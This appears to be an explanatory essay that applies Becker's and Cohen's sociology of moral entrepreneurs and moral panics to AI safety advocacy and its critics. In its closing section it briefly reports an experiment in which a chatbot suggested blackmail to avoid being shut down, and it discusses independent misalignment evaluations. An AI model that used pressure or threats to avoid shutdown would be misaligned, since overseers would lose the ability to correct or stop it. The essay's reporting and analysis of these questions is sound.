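# Moral entrepreneurs, moral panic and AI safety advocacy

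## What did Becker mean by moral entrepreneurs, and Cohen by moral panic?

The terms "moral entrepreneur" and "moral panic" come from the sociology of deviance, which studies how societies come to treat some conduct as wrong and how they respond to the people who engage in it. Both concern how people put a danger on the public agenda and win a rule against it. People who warn that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity are trying to do this, so critics of their campaign have readily adopted the terms.

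The American sociologist Howard Becker introduced the term "moral entrepreneur" in 1963, in a book about marijuana smokers and dance musicians. In 1972 Stanley Cohen, a sociologist working in Britain, used "moral panic" to describe the uproar over rival youth groups at English seaside resorts. Cohen drew on Becker's work, and later writers often treat the two ideas as one.

### Rule creators and rule enforcers

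Sociologists of the 1950s mostly asked why some people break rules. In *An Introduction to the Danish and Brazilian editions of Outsiders*, Becker (2005) recalled that these researchers relied on the police and the courts to identify the rule-breakers. But crime rates counted only the crimes people reported, and police forces often adjusted the figures to look effective. Becker wanted to study the accusers as well as the accused. In *Outsiders* (1963) he argued that "social groups create deviance by making the rules whose infraction constitutes deviance", so smoking marijuana, for example, is deviant only once someone forbids it.

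Shared values are too vague to produce rules on their own. A value such as self-control doesn't settle which drugs a country should ban, so someone has to notice a wrong, persuade others to care about it and press for a specific rule. Becker called such people moral entrepreneurs. They include rule creators, who campaign for new rules, and rule enforcers, who apply existing ones. "Entrepreneur" here refers to initiative, not making money.

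Becker's typical rule creator is the crusading reformer, a person so disturbed by some evil that they think the world cannot be right while it continues. The reformer holds an absolute ethic, sees nothing redeeming in the evil and is not particular about how it is ended. Becker found such people fervent and often self-righteous, but he did not dismiss them as busybodies, because many were humanitarians. Prohibitionists believed that drink kept people from a good life, and abolitionists wanted to improve slaves' lives as well as stop slave owners from doing wrong. Crusaders also tend to come from the upper levels of society and try to help those below them, whether or not those people want it. Their rank gives the cause weight that the argument alone might not.

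Because crusaders care about ends, they usually leave the drafting of the rule to professionals, who have interests of their own. Becker's example was the American "sexual psychopath" laws, which the criminologist Edwin Sutherland had studied. Frightening crimes led communities to set up committees, which consulted psychiatrists. The encyclopedia entry *Legislation of Morality* describes how those committees continued after the fear had subsided, and how legislatures ended up confining offenders under psychiatric supervision. The psychiatrists had responded to the public's demand for protection with a diagnosis and a role for their own profession.

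If a crusade succeeds, someone has to apply the new rule, so a government sets up an agency or gives an existing one more to do. A movement that began by persuading people becomes an organisation with staff and a budget, and the crusader loses an occupation. Some crusaders stop there. Others have come to enjoy the work, so they broaden their interest and find a new evil to denounce, until discovering wrongs becomes their profession. Crusaders who fail may drop the cause or carry on with fewer and fewer followers.

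Enforcers are different. A police officer, for example, may have no strong feeling about the content of a rule but still need it because the job exists to enforce it. Becker gave enforcers two concerns: to justify their position and to win respect from the people they deal with. Justifying the position is awkward because an agency that reports either complete success or complete failure gives people a reason to ask why they should keep paying for it. Enforcers therefore tend to claim, at once or in alternation, that their efforts are beating the problem and that the problem is worse than ever and calls for more resources. The need for respect affects daily decisions too, since an officer without time to deal with every offender may let a polite one go and arrest a rude one.

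This pragmatism eventually disappoints the people who wanted the rule. *Copyright Infringement and the Separated Powers of Moral Entrepreneurship* describes a modern example, in which American prosecutors chose unsympathetic defendants for copyright cases and avoided the backlash that rights holders met when they sued people themselves. Professional enforcers are less fervent than rule creators, so they may hold back where rule creators would continue. In Becker's account, crusaders who see enforcers holding back denounce them as lax, and the campaigning starts again.

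### The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937

Becker's main case was the federal law that effectively outlawed marijuana in the United States, though it was formally a revenue measure. The bill before a subcommittee of the Senate Finance Committee, in *Taxation of Marihuana* (1937), put an occupational tax on dealers and a tax on transfers, and required both to be on record. It was meant to stop people smoking the drug while still allowing industrial hemp and medical use.

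According to Becker, few Americans worried about marijuana before the 1930s, and the states that had laws against it enforced them loosely. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics, a Treasury agency that Harry Anslinger had run since 1930, then came to see marijuana use as wrongdoing that belonged in its jurisdiction "and moved to put it there". The Bureau helped states adopt a uniform drug law and gave journalists facts and figures. Three older values made its case easy to accept: people should keep control of themselves, they should not pursue ecstasy for its own sake, and they need protection from enslavement to a drug.

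Becker counted articles on marijuana in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines. He found four between July 1935 and June 1937 and seventeen in the next two years. Ten of the seventeen acknowledged the Bureau's help or used material traceable to it. He also found in the congressional hearings that makers of hempseed oil and birdseed had objected to the bill, and that officials had changed it to suit them. Marijuana smokers, who had no organisation and no respectable grounds for objecting, sent nobody to the hearings. Congress passed the Act, and Becker concluded that the Bureau's enterprise had created a new class of outsiders.

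Some details of Becker's account have not held up. A point-by-point historical review of *Outsiders* compares his twenty-one articles with the more than 200,000 that the index listed over those four years. Most of the twenty-one also appeared too late to have helped the bill, which became law in August 1937. Richard Bonnie and Charles Whitebread, in *The Forbidden Fruit and the Tree of Knowledge* (1970), found nine references to marijuana in the *New York Times* from January 1936 until the paper reported the signing. They still gave the Bureau the leading part, but said that its audience was Congress and that its attempt to arouse the public had failed. Even Congress paid little attention. When a House member asked what the bill was about, the majority leader replied that it concerned something called marihuana, which he believed was a narcotic of some kind.

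Timing is a harder problem for Becker than the thin press evidence. In the early 1930s the Bureau did not want responsibility for marijuana, and it promoted the uniform state law so that Congress would not have to act. Around 1935 it reversed itself. Becker admitted that he could not know the officials' motives, and "moral enterprise" does not explain why an agency would take up a cause in 1936 that it had turned away in 1931.

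In *Bureaucracy and Morality* (1968), Donald Dickson argued that Becker had given too much weight to moral conviction and too little to organisational survival. The Bureau's appropriations were shrinking in the mid-1930s, and a new menace gave Congress a reason to keep funding it. Dickson noted that federal narcotics officials had already widened their remit after the Harrison Act of 1914, through publicity and test cases in the courts. On this view, the crusade served the agency, which would have found another if marijuana had not been available.

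John Galliher and Allynn Walker, in *The Puzzle of the Social Origins of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937* (1977), doubted both versions. They found little sign, before the Act passed, of the national publicity drive that Becker and Dickson had both assumed, and they read the law as a largely symbolic measure that Congress approved without much thought. The psychiatrist and historian David Musto had already used Anslinger's papers in *The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937* (1972), where he accused earlier writers of making the Bureau a scapegoat. He argued that the pressure for the law came largely from the south-western states, where hostility to Mexican immigrants had extended to the drug.

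A narrower version of Becker's story survives all this. The Bureau did promote the bill and supply the horror stories used to support it. Its figures also fit Becker's theory of enforcers. According to the review of *Outsiders*, Anslinger gave high estimates of drug use when he wanted money or powers and low ones when he wanted credit for success. The case against marijuana changed too. From the 1930s to the mid-1960s, Americans heard that the drug made its users violent. After that, as Himmelstein shows in *From Killer Weed to Drop-Out Drug*, they heard that it made users drop out. The prohibition stayed in place even though the alleged harm had changed to nearly its opposite.

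The best-known example of moral enterprise went ahead with almost no public alarm, which shows that a moral entrepreneur can win a rule without a moral panic.

### Mods, rockers and folk devils

Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) opens by describing how a moral panic unfolds. A condition, event or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values and interests. The mass media present it in stereotyped form, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" defend those values against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The perceived threat then disappears, fades from view or gets worse. A panic may survive only in folklore or lead to new laws.

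Cohen drew this pattern from a case that began at Clacton, a resort on the Essex coast, over the Easter weekend of 1964. The weather was cold and wet, shopkeepers had few customers, and the young people visiting from London had little to do. Some were mods, who favoured sharp clothes and scooters, and others were rockers, who wore leather and rode motorcycles. Groups scuffled and threw stones. Riders roared up and down the seafront, a boy fired a starting pistol into the air, and people broke windows and wrecked some beach huts. The damage came to about £500. Police arrested 97 people, and the next day's national papers carried headlines about a "day of terror" and an invasion by "wild ones".

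Cohen sorted the coverage under three headings. Exaggeration and distortion included the vocabulary of riot and siege, as well as smaller changes such as writing "boats" when only one had been overturned. A youth who had no bank account told magistrates after a later disturbance, to show off, that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, and his remark became a stock proof that these hooligans had plenty of money. Prediction was the assumption, shared by reporters and officials, that the disturbances would happen again and be worse. Symbolisation was the process by which the word "mod" came to stand for a kind of delinquent, after which a haircut or a scooter was enough to identify one.

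Because of these images, newspapers and police forces began to notice incidents they would earlier have ignored, and to classify them as mods and rockers incidents. Police at the resorts stopped scooter riders, kept young people moving and marched some of them back to the railway station. Magistrates gave harsh sentences to set an example, and one in Margate called the defendants "sawdust Caesars". Parliament passed a Malicious Damage Act. Cohen adapted a model from the criminologist Leslie Wilkins to explain how such measures can worsen the trouble they are meant to stop. In this model, a group departs from the norm in some minor way, and the public, knowing the group only through the media, responds punitively. The punishment cuts the group off from conventional society. Its members come to think of themselves as deviant, band together and deviate further, which brings more punishment.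 Cohen insisted that this cycle is not inevitable. A group with little power and highly visible habits is the most likely to be caught in it.

The mods and rockers had by then become what Cohen called folk devils, "visible reminders of what we should not be". In the introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen asked why the racist murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager in London, and the official inquiry into how the police had handled it never set off a full moral panic. In his view, the case lacked three things that a panic needs. The first is a suitable enemy, one who is easy to denounce and has little power to answer back, and the police did not fit that description. The other two are a victim with whom the public readily identifies and a general agreement that the evil extends well beyond the single event.

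Becker's moral entrepreneurs are one of several sets of actors in Cohen's account. Cohen took Becker's study of the Marihuana Tax Act as a model of how public concern arises, and he described local action groups in the resorts that lobbied for harsher measures. But he gave a larger role to the mass media, whose ordinary reporting can produce indignation even when no one on the staff is crusading. Moral entrepreneurs exploit this effect of reporting to win support. One of Cohen's guesses about why panics fade was that the media or the entrepreneurs raise one false alarm too many.

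### Five criteria and three explanations

In *Moral Panics* (1994), the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the sequence Cohen had described into a checklist, which most later writers use. The right-hand column below applies their criteria to Cohen's case.

| Criterion | What it requires | The mods and rockers |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Worry about a group's conduct rises, and shows in polls, coverage or lobbying | Front-page stories and demands for action in Parliament |
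| Hostility | People regard the group as an enemy of respectable society | Magistrates' tirades from the bench |
| Consensus | A sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and that the group is to blame | Close agreement among press, police and politicians, less among the wider public |
| Disproportionality | Concern exceeds what the actual harm warrants | National alarm over a few hundred pounds of damage |
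| Volatility | The alarm flares up and dies away quickly | Headlines from 1964 to 1966, a memory by 1972 |

Consensus does not mean unanimity, and a panic may be limited to one region or class. Cohen was stricter about volatility than some of his successors and dismissed the phrase "permanent moral panic" as an oxymoron. Garland (2008), in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, thought the checklist left out two parts of Cohen's original account, a specifically moral element in the reaction and a belief that the conduct is a symptom of a deeper problem in society. Without them, any overreaction to a hazard would count as a moral panic.

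Goode and Ben-Yehuda also set out three theories of where panics start. In the grassroots theory, ordinary people are already afraid, and politicians and the press at most express that fear. In 1985, for example, parents in Queens, New York, kept thousands of children home because one pupil in the city's schools had AIDS. In the elite-engineered theory, a ruling group stirs up fear to distract the public from problems that threaten its own position, which is roughly how Stuart Hall and his colleagues explained the British alarm over mugging in the 1970s. In the interest-group theory, panics start with groups between the public and the elite, such as professional bodies, police forces, churches or campaigners, who gain influence, money or moral satisfaction when their issue gets more attention. Some therapists and evangelical groups gained in this way when they spread claims of Satanic child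 abuse in the 1980s. Becker's Bureau also fits this theory. Goode and Ben-Yehuda preferred a combination in which the public supplies the fear and organised groups direct it, so campaigners cannot start a panic about just any issue.

### Description and verdict

Four of the five criteria can be checked by watching how people react. An observer can count headlines, read polls and wait to see whether the fuss dies down. Disproportionality is different, because it compares the reaction with the danger, and somebody has to know how large the danger is. Hall and his colleagues, whom Garland quotes, spoke of alarm beyond what "a sober, realistic appraisal could sustain", which presupposes that such an appraisal is available. (How to get one, and whether anyone can, is a dispute of its own.)

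Cohen thought a moral panic could be about something real. Two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993. The panic was the reaction that followed, in which newspapers treated a very rare crime as a sign of a violent generation and blamed a horror film, *Child's Play 3*, though the police later found no evidence that the boys had seen it. Cohen wrote that calling a reaction a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated the extent or significance of what they are reacting to, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. The term is normally a criticism, but in 2002 he half-seriously proposed stirring up "good" moral panics about torture and massacre (the quotation marks are his).

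Calling someone a "moral entrepreneur" does not imply that they exaggerate. Becker's definition refers to what campaigners do, how sure they are and what becomes of them afterwards, so it can fit people who are entirely right. The abolitionists were moral entrepreneurs, but to call their alarm a moral panic, one would have to show that slavery was less terrible than they said.

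## Who describes warnings about AI as a moral panic, and what do they argue?

Most critics who apply this vocabulary to AI use the word "panic" but not "moral entrepreneur", so they have to show that the alarm exceeds the danger. Some write about fears that chatbots may harm teenagers, some about a general hostility to AI and its data centres, and some about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Evidence against one of these fears does little to weaken the others.

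Writers who describe warnings about AI as a moral panic seldom use Cohen's model. Picardo (2026) explicitly tests the model against AI in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, but he focuses on the AI policies that schools are now writing, which he expects to outlast the alarm.

### Ferguson and the chatbot lawsuit

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University in Florida, is a long-standing critic of claims that video games and other media harm the young. He defines a moral panic as occurring when part of a society believes that other members' behaviour or moral choices pose "a significant risk to the society as a whole". Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, adopted this definition in Technology Liberation Front's *Ongoing Series*, an index of blog posts on the subject. Thierer used "techno-panic" for a moral panic centred on a particular technology. He added that the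 effort to control the technology really defines a panic.

Neither Ferguson nor Thierer defines a moral panic as a reaction out of proportion to the danger. People who correctly believed that their neighbours were poisoning the river would meet Ferguson's definition, and under Thierer's, any campaign to regulate a technology starts to look like a panic, however dangerous the technology is. Both men plainly mean the word as a criticism, so they have to compare the alarm with the danger in each case.

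Ferguson described fears about chatbots as a moral panic in the 2025 Freethink article *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*. The article discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself in 2024 at the age of 14. Setzer had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother alleged that his conversations with the chatbot led to his death, and that the company had marketed to children a product it knew was dangerous.

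Ferguson compared the case to earlier lawsuits that blamed a suicide on entertainment. Families sued Ozzy Osbourne over a song in 1985, Judas Priest over supposed subliminal messages in 1990, the makers of the online game *EverQuest* in 2002, and Netflix over the series *13 Reasons Why* in 2021. He wrote that such suits generally failed because American law protects songs, shows and games as free speech, and because the plaintiffs struggled to show that the work had caused the death.

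Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. Ferguson leaned towards the view of the free speech group FIRE, which called her analysis cursory, but he allowed that text produced without intent or belief may not deserve the same protection as human expression.

Ferguson based his view of causation on the transcripts. News reports had often quoted a line in which the chatbot seemed to dismiss one of Setzer's reasons for holding back from suicide. Ferguson pointed out that the chatbot then told him, in the same message, not even to consider it. The chatbot later asked Setzer to come home, which some people read as a euphemism for suicide. Ferguson thought this was more likely part of the role play, in which "home" meant the fictional world.

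Ferguson's reading of the first message is persuasive, but it doesn't defeat the suit, because a product's design can harm a user even if no single message encourages the user to die. Ferguson also conceded that the chatbot "failed to warn anyone that a teen was contemplating suicide", and that a lawyer might argue this was negligence. But he argued that millions of people act out emotional crises with chatbots for fun, and that a system that reported every such scene would waste emergency workers' time. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Setzer's mother before any jury had considered causation.

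Ferguson wrote that language models were too new for anyone to know whether they damage young people's mental health, and he considered both answers possible. He argued that weak studies appear early in a moral panic and that lawmakers then rely on them. For example, he said that California's SB 243, a bill on chatbots and young people inspired by Setzer's case, relied on two studies that had not yet been peer reviewed. He also argued that news organisations have no reason to wait for better studies because fear sells, and he called moral panics "engines of profits". He proposed agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence of harm. Researchers would state falsifiable hypotheses, test them on decent samples with clinically validated measures, and disregard trivial effects.

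Some of the missing research has since begun to appear. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper that links extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide. Such a link may also arise because people in distress turn to chatbots more often, so Ferguson's demand for stronger tests still applies.

Ferguson's article doesn't mention extinction. It doesn't use the term "moral entrepreneurs" either, although it warns of "anti-media pressure groups" that sound much like them. His proposed test is also much easier to run on chatbots than on extinction, because researchers can compare teenagers who use chatbots with teenagers who don't, but have no such comparison for extinction. Other writers, including Thierer, extended the idea of a panic to people who warn about extinction.

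### Weiss-Blatt and the "AI panic"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, makes the charge in the most detail. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) direct it at warnings of extinction. They define a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They object to appeals to fear, and list signs such as religious language about godlike machines, allusions to *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of the costs. They also say that calling a response a technopanic does not mean the technology is harmless, and that many critics of AI argue in a level-headed way.

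These critics name specific people and organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in *Time* for a halt to all large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety followed in May with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The critics also name newspaper columnists and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who had accepted the charge in advance. Cohen had wished, half-seriously, for good moral panics, and Hoel argued for one. "Panic is necessary," he wrote, because people cannot deal with a threat to the species without getting worked up about it.

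Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors doubted that the pause letter expressed as much agreement as its thousands of signatures suggested. They cited interviews by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec with early signatories, most of whom did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. One disagreed with almost every line. The interviews are good evidence about the pause letter, but they don't apply to the May statement, whose only sentence was about extinction.

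They sorted the motives into two kinds. In "AI Panic Marketing", company leaders advertise a product's power by dwelling on its dangers. Their main example is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". "Panic-as-a-Business" is the work of organisations that exist to spread the warning. Weiss-Blatt had drawn the same contrast in 2023 in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, where she judged the second group worse because Altman at least had a product to sell, while their only product was the panic. Her second group resembles Becker's crusader who makes a profession of discovering wrongs, though she did not use his term. The phrase "moral panic" does appear in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, a critique of a talk by the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin.

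The best documented part of Weiss-Blatt's case is money. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year, she wrote that Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement, had spent half a billion dollars on extinction risk since 2014. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), she raised the figure to $1.6 billion. About $780 million came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and $665 million from a single gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, so two donors account for roughly nine-tenths of the total. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions. When campaigners later turned to the public, they had to pay for attention. One group's own YouTube videos drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single collaboration it paid for drew 1.6 million. Weiss-Blatt seems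 right that the movement did not begin at the grassroots.

Newspapers needed less persuading to cover warnings about AI. An editor at the *Guardian* said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios.

The evidence that all this influenced the public and politicians is weaker. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues thought two Monmouth University polls were perhaps the most revealing. The share of respondents worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 56 per cent in 2023. But Monmouth published the second poll in February 2023, before both open letters and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, so none of these can explain the rise. ChatGPT, then less than three months old, is a likelier cause. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues also pointed to nearly 600 AI bills in the American states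 by April 2024, but that total covers AI bills of every kind. Some of their examples of overreaction have nothing to do with extinction, such as Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT over privacy.

In her review of 2024, Weiss-Blatt presented the European Union's AI Act and California's bill SB 1047 as cautionary tales. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and by her account Tegmark had successfully pressed for it to cover general-purpose AI systems. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, later said that it was too broad and might not give companies enough legal certainty to go ahead. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener had worked on with the Center for AI Safety, would have made developers liable for certain harms. A coalition of academics and start-ups opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asking for workable rules grounded in evidence.

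Weiss-Blatt saw the same pattern in both cases, in which campaigners frighten people, fear builds support for strict rules, and those who listened come to regret it. SB 1047 lacks the last step, since it never became law and nobody had reason to regret it. Mazzini's remarks fit better, though he regretted how widely the Act applied and did not say that a false alarm had misled him.

She also concluded that the panic had peaked and then collapsed during 2024. This was premature, since by September 2026 Fortune (2026) was reporting that American politicians could now warn of human extinction without risking their careers.

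### Harper's extinction panic

Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College and researches the history of Western fears of extinction, uses "panic" in a sense that leaves the critic with less to prove. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Harper (2024) described extinction panics as short, intense periods of pessimism about humanity's future that follow rapid change in science, technology or world politics. He gave AI as one example, along with the climate, pandemics, falling birth rates and nuclear war. He did not cite Becker or Cohen.

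Most of his evidence is from the 1920s. In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote that mankind had for the first time acquired the tools for its own extermination, and wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a block of buildings. H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, both socialists, were just as gloomy. People also feared machines. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* imagined robots wiping out humanity. When it opened in Tokyo in 1923, it alarmed a biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, so much that he set out to build benevolent robots as a safeguard.

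Harper suggested that such panics are often elite panics, which prominent people create and curate because they fear losing their position as society changes. This resembles the elite-engineered theory of moral panics, except that Harper's elites share the fear they spread. He offered little proof of this motive. Churchill was moving to the right politically when he wrote his essay, but Harper admitted that this might be a coincidence.

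Harper says that a panic can have a real object. The nuclear scares of the Cold War, in his words, "were grounded in all-too-real threats", and he does not think the echo of the 1920s makes today's fears baseless. For Harper, fear turns into panic through fatalism, the conviction that humanity is too flawed to save itself. His criterion is fatalism rather than disproportionality, so even a justified fear can become a panic once people give up.

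Few of the campaigners on Weiss-Blatt's list would count as panicking by that standard, because they are asking governments to act. Yudkowsky came closest in 2022, when he called survival unattainable and proposed that humanity aim to die with dignity, but within a year he was demanding a worldwide shutdown. Harper wanted ambitious government programmes and international cooperation on AI and other existential risks. He noted that governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons less than a year after Churchill's essay.

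### Two columns from September 2026

The columnists who made the accusation when extinction warnings surged in September 2026 were less patient. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026) uses the full phrase "moral panic" to mean a popular delusion. Josh Hammer, a conservative commentator and an editor at *Newsweek*, wrote that both parties were unpopular as the midterm elections approached and needed a scapegoat, and that AI would serve as one. He cited a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity, and called this a major shift from December 2025, when another poll had found the country evenly divided over data centres.

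Hammer held the industry responsible for the change because its leaders had told the public that their product might end humanity. He saw Elon Musk's call for a slowdown as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that hurt its rivals. He argued that many moral panics have no basis in reality, citing the Salem witch trials and the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates of the Covid years. He called AI doomsaying a "digital COVID" and said a leader should resist it, as Donald Trump had done by calling it a hoax. He granted that some regulation was necessary and that a chatbot should not tell a troubled girl how to harm herself.

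The polls are not evidence of a sea change, because one asked about the fate of humanity and the other about data centres. The column continues to conflate the two fears and ends by defending data centres against people who want to shut them all down. Hammer addressed whether advanced AI could escape human control only through the comparisons. The comparison with Covid is awkward because the disease was real and the lasting dispute has been over the response.

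Hammer also disagreed with Weiss-Blatt's view that the companies benefit from fear because it is good advertising for a powerful product. He thought it was such bad advertising that Harvard Business School should teach it as a case study in how not to sell things.

Michael Lind took up the Covid comparison six days later in the title of *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), but his argument is about how to regulate AI. He started from an unlikely agreement between Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden. Both had said that prosecutors and courts could already deal with dangerous AI under existing law. Lind called this the rational position, provided that legislators modify the law where needed, and contrasted it with two alternatives.

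Lind objected to two alternatives, self-regulation by the industry and a comprehensive new law for AI, mainly because both treat AI as one technology. He saw it as a tool with separate uses in defence, commerce, communications and medicine. "There is no 'one' AI," he wrote, and he argued that each use should fall under the rules of its own sector. The legal scholar Aram Gavoor had defended self-regulation with examples of its success, but Lind replied that most of them came from industries that could do the public little harm.

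This is a sensible way to deal with a faulty diagnostic program. It is less useful in the case that worries the campaigners, where a general-purpose system escapes its developers' control before any hospital or bank uses it, and a prosecution afterwards might come too late.

### False, exaggerated, self-interested or a distraction

Hammer comes closest to saying that the warnings are false. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, is blunter and dismisses the existential threat as "nonsense with no basis in fact". It cites a series of failed predictions, including a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. By the commentary's own figure, Covid-19 then killed 7 million people in three years, so the example is weak evidence against people who worry about disasters.

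More critics think the warnings are exaggerated. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors belong in this group because of their concessions, although her Techdirt articles often go further and treat the danger as made up. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but the September conversation about it "absurd and irresponsible". In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom, which lets someone support the first and reject the second. Harper fits only loosely, since he thought panics are often "puffed up" but wanted governments to take the risk seriously.

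The most common argument is that the warnings are self-interested, but critics disagree about who is behind them. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blamed the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with cigarette makers, who decided at a 1953 meeting to answer damaging evidence by calling for more research. He argued that AI companies defend themselves differently, by flooding the debate with future risks. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, writing for a conservative site, also saw the panic as orchestrated, but thought AI itself was the target. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, denied that the warnings are only marketing. He wrote that the insiders who sound the alarm believe what they say,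 but that other people are free not to believe them.

Finally, some critics object to the warnings mainly because they distract from other problems. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues quote, said that science-fiction scenarios draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Karl Bode argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that the neglected danger is that American regulators no longer function. He wants regulators who can do their job, whereas Hammer, who also complains of panic over AI, fears what regulators would do with more power.

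## How well does AI safety advocacy fit the two models?

AI safety advocacy quite closely matches Becker's account of people who campaign for rules. It matches Cohen's account of a moral panic less well, mainly because campaigners and the public blame several different villains.

### Becker's rule creators

Campaigning for rules is the easiest feature to confirm. Supporters of the 2023 pause letter and SB 1047 were trying to restrict what AI developers may do. But those developers include some of the richest companies in the world, whereas Becker's crusaders usually set out to improve people of lower social standing. The marijuana smokers of 1937 sent nobody to Congress to speak for them. AI's defenders have super PACs, which can spend without limit on campaigns, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* lists Meta and OpenAI among the backers.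 The companies are closer to the birdseed makers, who got the 1937 bill changed.

The evidence on moral urgency is mixed. Jeffrey Ladish, who left the AI company Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." That matches the fervor Becker describes. But Becker's crusader also sees nothing good in the evil he fights, while many AI safety campaigners think advanced AI could do great good if it were developed more slowly. Unlike prohibitionists, who did not make alcohol, some campaigners build the technology they warn about. Dario Amodei, one of the best-known people to warn about AI, runs Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, worries that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them.

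AI safety advocacy relies on experts, as Becker's moral crusades did, but it divides the work less clearly. Becker described reformers who were outraged by a problem and left professionals to draft the rules. In AI, the professionals often raise the alarm themselves. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have both been warning the public about AI since 2023.

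Organised recruitment is another point of fit. In the spring of 2026, about a dozen experienced online creators completed the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that ended with an event in Berkeley, California. During the programme, 60 per cent of their output had to cover AI's effects on society, including jobs as well as extinction. The Future of Life Institute had separately funded 30 content projects.

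At the Berkeley event, Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, described rescuing one that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", drawing on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Cohen collected examples of newspapers writing headlines in much the same way. Not everyone who spreads the message believes it. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode paid for by the campaign group ControlAI, said he leaned towards finding it "silly to think AI would kill us".

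Becker expected a successful crusade to produce an agency, but AI safety advocacy gained permanent institutions before it had led to much legislation. In 2023 the British government set up an institute to test AI models, and non-profit evaluators such as METR do similar work.

Independent evaluators resemble Becker's rule enforcers only in part. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to resident bank examiners. METR can publish its findings, subject to narrow redactions, but it cannot fine a company or stop it releasing a model, whereas bank examiners work for a state that can punish the bank.

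Enforcers in Becker's account also justify their jobs by claiming both that they are winning and that the problem is worse than ever. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) partly fits this pattern. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through pursuing unintended goals, mainly because their abilities were limited. An organisation that depended on alarm would have had reason not to publish that. But METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which leaves evaluators with more work to do.

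### The autumn of 2026

Cohen's model starts with an incident, and one occurred on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Weeks of news coverage followed, and *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that his posts had drawn 173 million views by 25 September. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to the public had risen more in a week than in the previous year. Amodei published an essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

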